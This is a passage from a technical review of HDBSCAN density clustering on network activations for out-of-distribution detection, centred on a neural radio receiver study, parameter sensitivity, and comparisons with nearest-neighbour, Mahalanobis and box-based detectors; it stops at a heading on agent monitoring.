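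HDBSCAN should keep such a band in one cluster. Inputs at 5 dB and 20 dB may have quite different feature vectors, but inputs at every level in between connect them through a chain of short steps. A density cluster can therefore cover the whole band, whereas a detector that measured the distance to the average feature vector could wrongly flag inputs at both ends.

### How clusters without meaning can still detect

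The detector needs only a boundary around the dense region, whether that region corresponds to one concept, several or none. Signals with a delay spread of 1000 ns produced feature vectors that mostly lay outside the region, so the detector flagged them.

This result may be consistent with the failure to predict delay spread from the activations in any layer tested, because those predictions concerned delay spreads from 10 to 300 ns. Tuononen and colleagues suggest that one reason for the failure is the receiver's bandwidth of 5.76 MHz, which prevents it from distinguishing echoes less than about 174 ns apart. A delay spread of 1000 ns is almost six times that limit. It could change how the network's filters respond by making the channel vary faster across frequencies, even if the network never estimates the delay spread itself. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

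Almost all clustered reference points belong to the large cluster, so its birth distance acts as a single threshold for nearly every new input. That distance depends on where the large cluster split from its neighbour in the tree, which was probably one of the small clusters of 5 to 14 points. Although the small clusters have no meaning of their own, a few reference inputs that happened to lie close together probably determined how strict the detector was.

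HDBSCAN also could not have selected the large cluster without these small groups, because it does not select the root by default. With mean features, a minimum cluster size of 8 would eliminate both groups, and HDBSCAN would have to draw its boundary at another split. The difference in strictness between the two kinds of feature could therefore be partly due to where the small groups happened to lie.

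The band also suggests that the detector is likely to miss OOD inputs when a new condition moves their feature vectors along the band rather than away from it. For example, interference from another phone adds to the term $n_{ij}$ in the same way as noise. If the network responds to this interference as it would to a lower SNR, the feature vectors will stay on the band and the detector will accept them.

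### From single blocks to a radio link

Each input covers half a millisecond, so a detector that checked every block of a continuous transmission would make 2,000 decisions per second. Under ordinary conditions, it would raise about 164 false alarms per second with mean features and 420 with density features, too many for an operator to respond to each one.

The operator could instead count the flags over many blocks, since the delay spread at one location usually lasts much longer than half a millisecond. In 100 blocks, the detector with mean features would flag about 8 under ordinary conditions and 84 at a delay spread of 1000 ns. With density features, it would flag 21 and almost 100. If the errors in different blocks were independent, either kind of feature would separate the two conditions almost perfectly.

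However, consecutive blocks pass through nearly the same channel. If a phone is in a place whose echoes produce a feature vector outside every cluster, the detector may flag most of its blocks even though the delay spread is ordinary. The false alarm rate over many random channels doesn't measure how often this would happen at a single location.

### Conditions the experiment did not vary

All the OOD inputs had the same delay spread. The detector may work less well at 400 or 500 ns, where the signals are closer to those in the reference set, and these milder shifts could be more common in practice. Tuononen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one OOD scenario. They also don't report how well the receiver decoded the OOD signals, so it is unclear whether performance dropped on the signals the detector flagged.

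The paper clusters activations from several layers and with several settings, but reports detection rates for only one layer and one setting. It also does not repeat the experiment with newly trained receivers. Training starts from random weights, so a second receiver with the same accuracy could arrange its activations differently. Because the boundary seems to depend on a few small groups of points, the detection rates might change noticeably even if the overall band stayed the same.

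The experiment also used only simulated signals. Luostari, Korpi and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Reality*, trained DeepRx on simulated channels and tested it on real transmissions in a small cell. They found that training on more varied simulated channels helped it outperform conventional receivers. Tuononen and colleagues cite this work as a reason to give receivers a way to detect unfamiliar conditions. Real transmissions can differ from a simulation in many ways at once, including imperfections in the radio hardware, whereas the OOD test changed little more than the delay spread.

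## How parameter choices move the boundary

The radio receiver experiment measured detection at only one setting, but Tuononen and colleagues clustered the same 40,000 reference inputs at many other settings. All these inputs are ID, so the share that HDBSCAN leaves unclustered is a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. The estimate is probably a little low, because the detector flagged about 4 percentage points more of the new ID inputs than of the reference inputs at the one setting where they tested both. The runs at other settings included no OOD inputs, so nobody knows how the miss rate changes.

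### Minimum cluster size

The table gives the number of unclustered inputs on B1-PRE, the layer from the detection test, without UMAP.

| Minimum cluster size | Excess of mass, density features | Excess of mass, mean features | Leaf, density features | Leaf, mean features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 316 (0.8%) | 721 (1.8%) | 37,283 | 37,151 |
| 5 | 6,885 (17.2%) | 1,614 (4.0%) | 39,146 | 38,947 |
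| 7 | 22,137 (55.3%) | 11,007 (27.5%) | 39,510 | 39,231 |
| 9 | 24,623 (61.6%) | 8,659 (21.6%) | 39,542 | 39,271 |
| 11 | 18,543 (46.4%) | 8,935 (22.3%) | 39,594 | 39,410 |
| 13 | 18,595 (46.5%) | 37,495 (93.7%) | 39,653 | 39,360 |
| 15 | 18,389 (46.0%) | 37,764 (94.4%) | 39,756 | 38,811 |
| 17 | 18,699 (46.7%) | 37,126 (92.8%) | 39,436 | 38,738 |
| 19 | 19,182 (48.0%) | 37,334 (93.3%) | 39,838 | 38,802 |

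With density features and excess-of-mass selection, raising the minimum cluster size from 3 to 7 increases the estimated false alarm rate from about 1% to 55%. This increase is surprisingly large, since seven inputs are less than 0.02% of the reference set. With mean features, the rate stays near 22% at sizes 9 and 11, then rises to 94% at size 13.

The parameter also gives only coarse control over the false alarm rate. With density features, a user aiming for about 5% would get 0.8% at size 3, 17.2% at size 5 and much higher rates at every larger size in the sweep.

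### Why a small change can cause a large jump

The paper does not explain these jumps. One explanation follows from how HDBSCAN builds its condensed tree, but confirming it would require the receiver's condensed trees.

HDBSCAN excludes the root by default, so a cluster that holds most of the data can appear only when the root splits. The root splits when a group of at least the minimum size breaks away, since smaller groups just fall out of it. That group may be tiny, but the point at which it breaks away determines how many points have already been lost and sets the main cluster's birth distance, which is the detector's threshold for new inputs.

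Consider fourteen points on a line, with the core distance as the distance to the nearest other point:

- a trio at −6, −5 and −4
- two groups of four, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and at 4.5, 5.5, 6.5, 7.5
- a thinning tail at 9.5, 12 and 15

HDBSCAN removes edges of length 4, 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and finally 1.

| Minimum cluster size | What happens | Unclustered | Birth distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trio breaks away at 4, and the other 11 points become one cluster | 0 of 14 | 4 |
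| 4 | The trio and the tail fall out, and the root splits at 1.5 into the two groups of four | 6 of 14 | 1.5 |
| 5 | No two pieces are ever large enough, so the root never splits | 14 of 14 | None |

At size 3, the 11-point cluster could split into two groups of four, but excess-of-mass selection keeps it whole because its stability is 3.82 and theirs totals 2.67. A new input at 11 has a mutual reachability distance of 2 to its closest reference point, 9.5. The detector accepts this input at size 3, where the threshold is 4. At size 4, the point at 9.5 is unclustered, so the detector flags the input. At size 5, the root never splits, as with the nine points from the earlier sections.

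The receiver results fit this explanation. With mean features and a minimum cluster size of 5, the two side groups had only 6 and 7 members. Neither could qualify as a cluster at a minimum of 9, by which point the number of unclustered inputs had risen from 1,614 to 8,659. HDBSCAN selected two clusters at a minimum of 11 but six at 13, and those six contain only 2,505 inputs in total. A side group of 11 or 12 members would account for the jump, because it would qualify at 11 but not at 13. This is a guess, since Tuononen and colleagues list the cluster sizes only for a minimum of 5.

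A larger minimum cluster size can also reduce the number of unclustered inputs, as it did with density features when the minimum rose from 9 to 11. When small splits disappear from the tree, excess-of-mass selection may keep a large parent cluster instead of its children. The number of selected clusters fell from six to two at the same step, which is consistent with this.

### The claim that density features are more stable

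Tuononen and colleagues write that density features generally gave more stable results. Their examples, both with mean features, are the jump at size 13 on B1-PRE and the large share of unclustered inputs on OUT-POST. The next table shows the share of unclustered inputs on the other two layers, again with excess-of-mass selection and no UMAP.

| Minimum cluster size | B3-POST, density | B3-POST, mean | OUT-POST, density | OUT-POST, mean |
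|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.1% | 52.6% | 76.9% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 1.4% | 53.6% | 78.6% |
| 7 | 16.3% | 8.2% | 55.4% | 83.3% |
| 9 | 5.1% | 32.8% | 56.5% | 82.7% |
| 11 | 13.1% | 31.4% | 78.6% | 83.5% |
| 13 | 45.8% | 40.7% | 63.3% | 86.9% |
| 15 | 46.1% | 39.7% | 61.4% | 86.4% |
| 17 | 46.8% | 34.1% | 55.9% | 85.6% |
| 19 | 47.5% | 34.7% | 56.2% | 84.6% |

Measured by the largest change between neighbouring sizes, density features are less stable than mean features on two of the three layers. On B3-POST the largest change is 33 percentage points with density features and 25 with mean features, and on OUT-POST it is 22 and 5. Only B1-PRE supports the claim that density features are more stable, with a largest change of 38 points for density features and 71 for mean features.

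Even on B1-PRE, density features are more stable only because of the jump at size 13. Between sizes 3 and 11, the largest change is 38 points with density features and 23 with mean features. On OUT-POST, density features leave fewer inputs unclustered at every size, but that does not mean the number varies less with size.

Few of these settings would make a usable detector, because only nine of the 54 combinations of layer, features and size with excess-of-mass selection leave less than 10% of the inputs unclustered. None of the nine is on OUT-POST, and eight have a minimum cluster size of 7 or less.

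### Neighbour count

The hdbscan library sets the neighbour count equal to the minimum cluster size by default (Bot, McInnes and Aerts, 2025, *Persistent Multiscale Density-based Clustering*). Tuononen and colleagues mention no separate neighbour count, so their sweeps probably raised both parameters together.

A larger neighbour count smooths the density estimate, so small peaks disappear from the hierarchy. This can remove a side group, just as a larger minimum cluster size can. Each point in a group of six has only five others in the group, so with a neighbour count of 6 its core distance reaches outside the group. The six points then normally fall out one at a time instead of breaking away together. It isn't possible to tell from the receiver tables which of the two parameters caused a given jump.

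Changing the neighbour count also moves the boundary, even when the clusters stay the same. In the example with nine points (0 to 3, 10 to 13, and 25), a detector with a neighbour count of 1 accepts inputs between −7 and 20. With a count of 3, the two groups still separate at a distance of 7, but the detector now measures a new input's distance to its third nearest reference point. An input at −6 is 8 away from its third nearest point, 2, so the detector now flags it. The accepted range shrinks to between −5 and 19. The upper end moves less because the point at 25 counts as one of the three neighbours there. *Unsupervised Learning Eigenstate Phases of Matter* (2019), a physics paper that uses HDBSCAN, likewise describes a larger neighbour count as more conservative, with more points labelled as noise.

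Users can separate the two effects by fixing the neighbour count. *MorphoCluster* (2020) describes a tool for labelling plankton images in groups. The tool sets the count to 1 and varies only the minimum cluster size. HDBSCAN rejects most of the images as noise, which the paper presents as an advantage because the remaining clusters are very pure. In a detector, the same behaviour would flag most ordinary inputs as out-of-distribution.

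Fixing the neighbour count also saves time, because the spanning tree stays the same and only the condensing and selection steps need repeating. Tuononen and colleagues estimate that their parameter runs on the receiver took 782 hours. To vary the neighbour count quickly, Ghosh and colleagues use CORE-SG, which extracts the hierarchies for a range of counts in about the time it takes to run HDBSCAN twice.

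### Leaf selection

Leaf selection left more than 37,000 of the 40,000 inputs unclustered at every size on B1-PRE. The unclustered share ranged from 79.5% to 99.6% across all three layers, so a detector built this way would flag most ordinary inputs.

With density features and a minimum size of 5, the 91 leaf clusters contained 854 inputs in total, or about nine each. *Significance Mode Analysis (SigMA) for hierarchical structures* (2022), an astronomy paper, points out that leaf clusters only have to meet the minimum size, with no test of stability, so random fluctuations in density can strongly affect them. A single mass of points has many such fluctuations. Raising the minimum size to 19 reduced the number of clusters to four, but the rest of the mass remained outside them.

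The earlier result, in which HDBSCAN left 73% to 95% of ImageNet photographs unclustered, also came from leaf selection, with mean features and a minimum cluster size of 5. Tuononen and colleagues used 12,832 photographs and two late stages of ResNet-50. The unclustered share depended on the sample size, and density features did no better. Excess-of-mass selection and smaller minimum cluster sizes both reduced the share.

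Thin sampling may be part of the reason. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the sample contains only about 13 photographs of each, which may be too few to form dense regions. Tuononen and colleagues did not test OOD detection on this network.

### Merging distance

The merging distance (`cluster_selection_epsilon`) sets the minimum distance at which a selected cluster can have split from its parent. If a selected cluster split off at a shorter distance, the library replaces it with its closest ancestor that split off above the limit. Bot and colleagues describe the result as a blend of DBSCAN and HDBSCAN.

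Suppose leaf selection chose the two trios from the earlier example, at 10, 11, 12 and at 13.5, 14.5, 15.5. Both have a birth distance of 1.5. With a merging distance of 2, the library replaces them with their parent, which also includes the straggler at 17.5 and has a birth distance of 7. The threshold therefore rises from 1.5 to 7 rather than to 2, so the merging distance doesn't give fine control over the boundary either. An input at 20, 2.5 from the straggler, would then be accepted instead of flagged. The user would have to program this threshold check, because `approximate_predict` ignores the merging distance.

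Merging can undo a split deep in the tree, but it can't recover points that fell out before the root split. In the fourteen-point example with a minimum size of 4, the two groups of four are direct children of the root, so they can merge only if the user allows the root as a cluster. Otherwise, the other six points stay unclustered at any merging distance.

### Permission for a single cluster

If the user allows a single cluster, HDBSCAN can select the root of the hierarchy as a cluster. With a minimum size of 5, all fourteen points then belong to one cluster. But the root's birth distance is infinite, so the user has to set a cutoff. The detector then accepts any input whose mutual reachability distance to the reference set is below that cutoff. This is DBSCAN\* at one radius, so the hierarchy no longer affects the boundary.

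Permission doesn't mean that excess-of-mass selection will choose the root. Suppose nearly all of $n$ points stay in the root until level $\lambda_b$, then form one main cluster, which they leave at an average level of $\bar\lambda$. The two stabilities are approximately

$$S(\text{root}) \approx n\lambda_b, \qquad S(\text{main}) \approx n(\bar\lambda - \lambda_b)$$

HDBSCAN therefore selects the root if $\bar\lambda < 2\lambda_b$, which means that points typically leave the main cluster at more than half its birth distance. This may well be true of the receiver features, because distances in high-dimensional spaces differ little. Tuononen and colleagues do not report a run with this option, although it seems suited to data that form a single mass.

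### Size of the reference set

Adding reference data can reduce coverage. With leaf selection, mean features and a minimum cluster size of 5, the share of unclustered receiver inputs rose from 59% to 97% as Tuononen and colleagues added data. The number of clusters also rose, while their average persistence tended to fall.

A fixed minimum cluster size becomes less effective at excluding chance clusters as the dataset grows. Five points are 0.5% of a set of 1,000 but about 0.01% of a set of 40,000, and a larger set has more places where five points lie close together by chance. Each of these clumps can become a leaf cluster, and HDBSCAN then labels the points around it as noise.

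Distances also shrink as the reference set grows, though slowly when the data spread over many dimensions. If $n$ points fill $d$ dimensions, the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour is roughly proportional to $n^{-1/d}$. With ten dimensions, ten times as much data shortens it by about 21%. Settings tuned on a small sample can therefore give a different boundary on the full set. The excess-of-mass sweeps all used 40,000 inputs, so the sizes at which the jumps occurred may not apply to other reference sets.

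### Choosing settings by held-out false alarms

Without OOD examples, a user can't measure the miss rate, but testing the detector on ID inputs held out from the clustering still gives the false alarm rate. Tuononen and colleagues ran this check, the most direct one available, on real network features, but at only one parameter setting for each kind of feature.

It makes more sense to decide on a tolerable false alarm rate first than to pick the setting with the fewest false alarms, since a detector that accepts every input has none. At a minimum cluster size of 3 with density features, over 99% of the receiver's reference inputs were in a cluster, but the boundary may have been loose enough to accept many OOD inputs too. The jumps make it hard to reach a chosen false alarm rate by changing the minimum cluster size.

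A graded score avoids this difficulty because its threshold controls the false alarm rate, whichever side group set the birth distance. The user can choose a setting that clusters nearly all the reference inputs, then place the threshold so that, say, 5% of the held-out inputs exceed it. The standard error of a 5% rate is about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 held-out inputs and about 0.2 with 10,000.

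### Choosing settings by persistence

The library's persistence score could serve as a guide without labels or held-out data. The receiver sweeps allow a check of how well this would work. The table shows the size at which the most persistent cluster scored highest, using excess-of-mass selection without UMAP.

| Layer and features | Size with highest persistence | Unclustered at that size | Fewest unclustered at any size |
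|---|---|---|---|
| B1-PRE, density | 17 | 46.7% | 0.8% |
| B1-PRE, mean | 9 | 21.6% | 1.8% |
| B3-POST, density | 17 | 46.8% | 0.9% |
| B3-POST, mean | 19 | 34.7% | 0.1% |
| OUT-POST, density | 3 | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| OUT-POST, mean | 3 | 76.9% | 76.9% |

In four of the six cases, choosing the setting by persistence leaves between a fifth and a half of the reference inputs unclustered, although another setting leaves less than 2%. In the other two, it gives the best coverage of any setting but still leaves more than half of the inputs unclustered. Persistence does not measure how much of the data a cluster covers, so it is a poor guide to the false alarm rate.

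### DBCV

DBCV, the validity index that Moulavi and colleagues published in 2014, compares the longest link inside each cluster $C$, $\ell(C)$, with the shortest distance to another cluster, $s(C)$:

$$V(C) = \frac{s(C) - \ell(C)}{\max\{s(C),\ \ell(C)\}}$$

Both are versions of the mutual reachability distance, calculated without the points at the ends of the cluster's spanning tree. The overall index is the average of $V(C)$ weighted by cluster size, with unclustered points counted as zero. The receiver figures are consistent with this. With mean features, the main cluster scored 0.0578 and held 38,373 of the 40,000 inputs, which gives an overall index of 0.055.

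A score of 0.0578 means that the gap between the main cluster and its nearest neighbour is only about 6% wider than the longest link inside the main cluster. With density features, the main cluster scored 0.0170, so the gap is less than 2% wider. These narrow margins are consistent with the side groups being accidental and with a slight change in settings being able to remove the split.

DBCV has one advantage over persistence for this purpose, because unclustered points lower the score. However, it doesn't measure where OOD inputs will fall, and a well-separated clustering may still have a loose outer boundary. Tuononen and colleagues report DBCV for B1-PRE only at a minimum size of 5, so it is unclear whether choosing settings by DBCV would have avoided the bad ones in their sweep. They also caution that scores from different features and distance measures are hard to compare. *Unsupervised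 Learning Eigenstate Phases of Matter* suggests using DBCV-style validation to help choose the neighbour count, but for physics data, not network activations.

### GLOSH profiles

Ghosh and colleagues propose a way to choose the neighbour count for GLOSH, the outlier score based on the HDBSCAN tree. They compute each point's score at every neighbour count from 2 up to a maximum such as 100 and call the resulting list the point's GLOSH profile. Their method, Auto-GLOSH, then looks for the count at which the scores settle down:

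1. At each neighbour count $k$, sort the scores of all points into a sequence $S_k$.
2. Compute how much neighbouring sequences differ, as $1 - |\rho(S_k, S_{k+1})|$, where $\rho$ is their correlation.
3. Plot these differences and draw a straight line from the highest value to the last one.
4. Choose the count at the elbow, the point on the curve furthest from that line.

A companion method, POLAR, sets the threshold. It sorts the scores at the chosen count, finds the knee where they start to rise steeply, and fits a straight line to the scores before the knee. It then extends the line to the end of the sequence. The threshold is the score beyond the knee that is closest to the line's value at that point.

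Ghosh and colleagues tested the methods on 69 data sets with artificial outliers. Auto-GLOSH usually matched or nearly matched GLOSH's best result at any neighbour count. It did less well with some outliers close to the clusters. On one medical data set, for example, 66% of its top-ranked points were true outliers, compared with 100% for GLOSH at the best neighbour count.

Ghosh and colleagues used artificial outliers because GLOSH and several other detectors often failed on the outliers already labelled in the real data sets. Even with the best neighbour count, only 13% of the points GLOSH ranked highest were true outliers in a set of newsgroup texts, and only 3% in a set of spinal measurements. They argue that many labelled outliers don't lie in sparse regions. OOD inputs whose features overlap with those of ID inputs would cause the same failure.

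The test also differs from OOD detection because HDBSCAN clustered the outliers along with the rest of the data. In a reference set of ID inputs, any knee in the scores would separate ordinary inputs from rare but legitimate ones. POLAR would still choose a threshold at that knee, but the user could not set the false alarm rate in advance. The image and text sets may consist of features from pretrained networks, but none of the tests involved new inputs to a monitored network.

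### PLSCAN

The choice of minimum cluster size is one of the trickiest parts of using HDBSCAN, according to *Multi-Resolution Clustering with PLSCAN*, a documentation page for fast_hdbscan, a faster version of the algorithm. Bot and colleagues introduced PLSCAN, which removes this parameter but keeps the neighbour count.

PLSCAN works out which clusters would be leaves at every possible minimum size. This takes only one condensed tree, because a larger minimum removes branches without changing the distances at which the others join. If a cluster is a leaf for minimum sizes above $s_{\min}$ and up to $s_{\max}$, its size persistence is

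$$p = s_{\max} - s_{\min}$$

PLSCAN adds up the persistence of all the leaves that exist at each minimum cluster size, then chooses the size with the highest total. The user can also inspect the clusterings at other peaks in this total.

Bot and colleagues compared PLSCAN with HDBSCAN on 17 data sets. With a neighbour count of 4, the average adjusted Rand index was 0.72 for PLSCAN, 0.58 for HDBSCAN with excess-of-mass selection and 0.16 with leaf selection. PLSCAN was also less sensitive to the neighbour count. In these tests, HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size was equal to the neighbour count, so part of PLSCAN's advantage comes from being able to use a larger minimum.

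Some of the data were network features: CIFAR-10 photographs encoded by CLIP, newsgroup texts encoded by a MiniLM model, and music clips described by 1,280 learned features. Switching from excess-of-mass selection to PLSCAN raised the index from 0.59 to 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.40 to 0.49 on the newsgroup texts. But Bot and colleagues first reduced every data set to at most 50 dimensions with UMAP, and calculated the index only on points that belonged to a cluster. A method could therefore score well while leaving many points unclustered, which would mean false alarms in a detector.

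PLSCAN may also work poorly on data that forms a single mass, because it can select only leaves. In the fourteen-point example, the trio and the two groups of four are leaves at a minimum size of 3, only the groups of four are leaves at size 4, and there are no leaves at size 5. The 11-point cluster that included the tail is never a leaf, so PLSCAN leaves the tail unclustered whichever size it chooses. The fast_plscan package includes an `approximate_predict` function for new points, so a user could still build a detector on PLSCAN and measure its false alarm rate on held-out ID inputs.

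## How it compares with other detectors on the same kind of features

HDBSCAN has two simpler alternatives that use the same feature vectors. The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far a new input is from individual reference vectors. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far it is from an average of the reference vectors, adjusted for how much those vectors vary in each direction.

### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

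Let $z(x)$ be the feature vector of a new input and $z_{(k)}$ the $k$-th closest reference vector. The score is the distance between them:

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \left\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \right\rVert$$

The detector flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The user chooses $k$, the distance measure and the threshold, which could be set so that 95% of held-out ID inputs score below it. Yahiaoui and colleagues report that scaling every feature vector to length 1 first tends to improve detection on images. The method needs no class labels, but it must store the reference vectors and search them for every new input.

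*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* argues that its nearest-neighbor method is more flexible than earlier methods because it assumes nothing about the shape of the feature distribution. On the same ImageNet network, the method reduced FPR95 by 24.77% compared with SSD+, which uses Mahalanobis distance.

### Mahalanobis distance

For a class $c$ with mean feature vector $\mu_c$, the Mahalanobis distance is

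$$D_c(x) = \sqrt{(z(x) - \mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (z(x) - \mu_c)}$$

All classes share the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the reference vectors vary around their own class means. The detector takes the smallest $D_c$ as its score. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the two are uncorrelated. An input 15 units from the mean in the first direction has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.5, while an input 5 units away in the second has a distance of 5. Euclidean distance would rank the first input as farther away.

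Without labels, the user can compute one overall mean and covariance matrix, which give a single distance $D_0$. The relative Mahalanobis detector uses both $D_0$ and the class distances $D_c$. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement* (2025) describes it as a refinement that adds one Gaussian for all ID data. The detector's score is the smallest value of $D_c^2 - D_0^2$ across classes, so the contributions of directions that carry no class information largely cancel out.

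The table compares the detectors for 50,000 reference vectors of 512 numbers in ten classes.

| Detector | Settings besides a threshold | Needs labels | Numbers stored | Distances per new input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-th nearest neighbour | k | No | 25.6 million | Up to 50,000 |
| Mahalanobis, class means | None | Yes | 267,264 | 10 |
| Mahalanobis, overall mean | None | No | 262,656 | 1 |
| HDBSCAN | Minimum cluster size, neighbour count, selection method | No | 25.6 million, plus the tree | Up to 50,000 |

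HDBSCAN also has to compute about 1.25 billion distances once to build the clusters. The nearest-neighbour detector skips this step, and the Mahalanobis detector replaces it with a single pass over the data and one matrix inversion.

### What the clusters add

HDBSCAN and the nearest-neighbour detector both work without labels and can follow irregular shapes. HDBSCAN also has a separate distance threshold for each cluster, the cluster's birth distance.

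The fifteen points that DBSCAN could not separate with one radius illustrate the effect of these thresholds. They form two tight groups, from 0 to 0.4 and from 1.0 to 1.4, and a loose group at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. With a neighbour count of 1 and a minimum cluster size of 3, HDBSCAN selects all three groups, with a birth distance of 0.6 for each tight group and 8.6 for the loose one. A nearest-neighbour detector needs a threshold of at least 1 to accept every position between the loose points.

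| New input | Distance to the nearest reference point | Nearest neighbour, threshold 1 | HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.9 | Accepted | Flagged |
| 26 | 8 | Flagged | Accepted |

HDBSCAN makes the better decision for the point at 2.3, which is nine times as far from the tight group as that group's points are from each other. But it accepts the point at 26, four spacings beyond the end of the loose group, because the loose group is far from the others. A GLOSH score cutoff of 0.8 would instead accept points within five spacings of any group, which is a distance of 0.5 for the tight groups and 10 for the loose one.

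Clusters should help most when the features form separate groups, as they often do in the last layers of a classifier. Suppose the features of two classes are spread around −10 and 10 with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0, where there are no data, so a detector that measures distance from the overall mean gives an input at 0 the lowest possible outlier score and misses it. A detector that measures distance from the nearest class mean flags this input easily, because it is 10 standard deviations away.

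The HDBSCAN label does not mark a point midway between two clusters as an outlier, because the point lies well within their birth distance, the distance at which the two clusters split apart. This boundary becomes looser as the network separates its classes better. A graded score with its own threshold solves the problem, but it makes the detector nearly the same as the nearest-neighbour method.

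The case for clustering is therefore strongest when the features form groups that the labels don't describe, for example when one class contains several distinct kinds of image. Even then, clustering has to outperform nearest-neighbour search, which doesn't need groups.

### A continuous band and a single Gaussian

A network with a continuous output is less likely to form separate clusters. Tuononen and colleagues later revised their receiver paper and retitled it *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers*. In the new abstract, they again report that the activations form a continuous band ordered by signal-to-noise ratio, not discrete clusters, and they argue for detectors that follow this band. The best detector was a Gaussian one that uses Mahalanobis distance on mean activations. Earlier layers worked better than later ones.

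The abstract gives this ranking without scores, so it doesn't show how far ahead the Gaussian detector was. The first version of the paper included tests of HDBSCAN labels only.

The Gaussian detector probably succeeds because of the band's shape. The receiver's features vary a lot along the band and much less across it. Mahalanobis distance accounts for this, so a small step off the band can count for more than a large step along it. HDBSCAN with Euclidean distance applies the same threshold in every direction. If the threshold is wide enough to bridge the sparse parts of the band, HDBSCAN also accepts inputs the same distance to the side of the band.

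A Gaussian fits a sharply bent band poorly. If reference points are spread evenly along the upper half of a circle of radius 10, their mean is about 6.4 above the circle's centre and 3.6 below the nearest reference point, at the top of the arc. An input at the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, while the reference points have distances from about 1.0 to 2.5. A nearest-neighbour detector would flag this input, and HDBSCAN would too if the birth distance were below 3.6. Tuononen and colleagues' result suggests that the receiver's band does not bend this way, or that their OOD signals did not land inside the bend.

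The revised abstract also reports that OOD signals with high speeds remained difficult to detect. In the first version, Tuononen and colleagues found that speed had little influence on the receiver's activations. Feature vectors from fast-moving phones may therefore stay within the band, in which case no boundary drawn around the band would detect them.

### Clusters in image classifiers

Fraunhofer's study of CIFAR-10 networks tested distance from the centre of the nearest cluster as well as distance from one overall centre. The nearest-cluster distance worked well for a network trained to pull images of the same class together. This result supports using groups in classifier features, but it provides little evidence about density clustering, because Fraunhofer describes detectors based on centres and does not mention HDBSCAN.

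Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring, the method that Yahiaoui and colleagues propose, makes heavier use of clusters. Like the bounding-box method it extends, it draws boxes around groups of training images within each class. The clustering compares only how often each channel is active, as a share of the positions in its grid. The boxes around the groups also cover each channel's minimum and maximum and the activations of the last hidden layer. For a new input, the simplest version of the score counts how many of these values lie outside the box:

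$$s(x) = \min_{C} \sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[\phi_i(x) \notin \left[L_{C,i},\ U_{C,i}\right]\right]$$

Here $\phi_i(x)$ is the $i$-th value, and $L_{C,i}$ and $U_{C,i}$ are the smallest and largest that value gets in group $C$. The minimum runs over all groups in the predicted class. Another version computes this score for every class and takes their average, weighted by the network's class probabilities.

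Yahiaoui and colleagues compared the method with established detectors on two kinds of OOD images. Far-OOD images, such as textures, differ strongly from the ID data, while near-OOD images show unfamiliar categories that resemble the ID ones. The table gives average AUROC for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet, far | ImageNet, near |
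|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.880 | 0.852 | 0.760 |
| Mahalanobis, class means | 0.897 | 0.842 | 0.743 | 0.554 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.922 | 0.898 | 0.864 | 0.770 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.930 | 0.906 | 0.902 | 0.711 |
| Boxes, predicted class | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.755 |
| Boxes, weighted by class probability | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.951 | 0.786 |

The boxes do well, but they use more layers than the nearest-neighbour detector. When Yahiaoui and colleagues restricted the boxes to the last hidden layer, the scores on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.925 for far-OOD images and 0.900 for near-OOD images, slightly below the nearest-neighbour detector's. The advantage on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from the extra layers rather than the clusters.

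Extra layers don't always help. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, adding three convolutional layers raised the far-OOD score from 0.835 to 0.900 but lowered the near-OOD score from 0.796 to 0.771. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute the drop to early layers responding to simple patterns that near-OOD images share with ID images.

They also compared four ways of forming the groups. These did not include HDBSCAN, but they did include single linkage, the method most similar to it. Complete linkage, which merges groups according to their two most distant members, gave the best far-OOD results. K-means did worse, and average linkage usually fell between complete and single linkage. With single linkage, the AUROC hardly changed as the number of groups increased.

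Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute the single-linkage result to its long, thin groups, which leave much of their boxes empty. This objection applies to boxes more than to HDBSCAN. Suppose a group runs diagonally from (0, 0) to (10, 10). Its box includes the corner at (0, 10), about 7 away from the nearest member. The HDBSCAN detector draws no box, so it accepts that corner only if the group's birth distance is above 7. The result therefore shows that the best clustering method depends on how the detector uses the clusters, but it is not evidence that density clusters make poor detectors.

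Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, also cluster activations but combine several layers. They use k-means for their main aim, explaining a network's decisions. For OOD detection, they reduce each layer's activations to six statistics: the maximum, minimum, mean, variance, skewness and norm. They then fit a mixture of Gaussians to these statistics and label each input with its most likely component. If an input's likelihood in a layer is too low, its label there is −1, much like an unclustered point in HDBSCAN. The sequence of labels across the layers is the input's path, and the detector flags inputs whose paths were rare in the training set.

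This detector averaged an AUROC of 0.97 on each of three ID data sets (faces, house numbers and CIFAR-10). Deep k-nearest neighbours, which checks an input's neighbours at every layer, scored 0.83, 0.95 and 0.79. However, two of the seven OOD sets in each average were pure noise, which may be easier to detect than natural images. Kroeger and Bindschaedler also used a collection of random images to help choose the number of clusters, and one of the seven OOD sets came from that same collection.

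They did not test HDBSCAN, and they rejected DBSCAN because it took too much computation for a large vision transformer. Computation is less of a problem for the six-number summaries, because the hdbscan library can use its faster algorithm on such short vectors. It is unclear whether HDBSCAN would find useful groups in the summaries.

### HDBSCAN as a rival in agent monitoring

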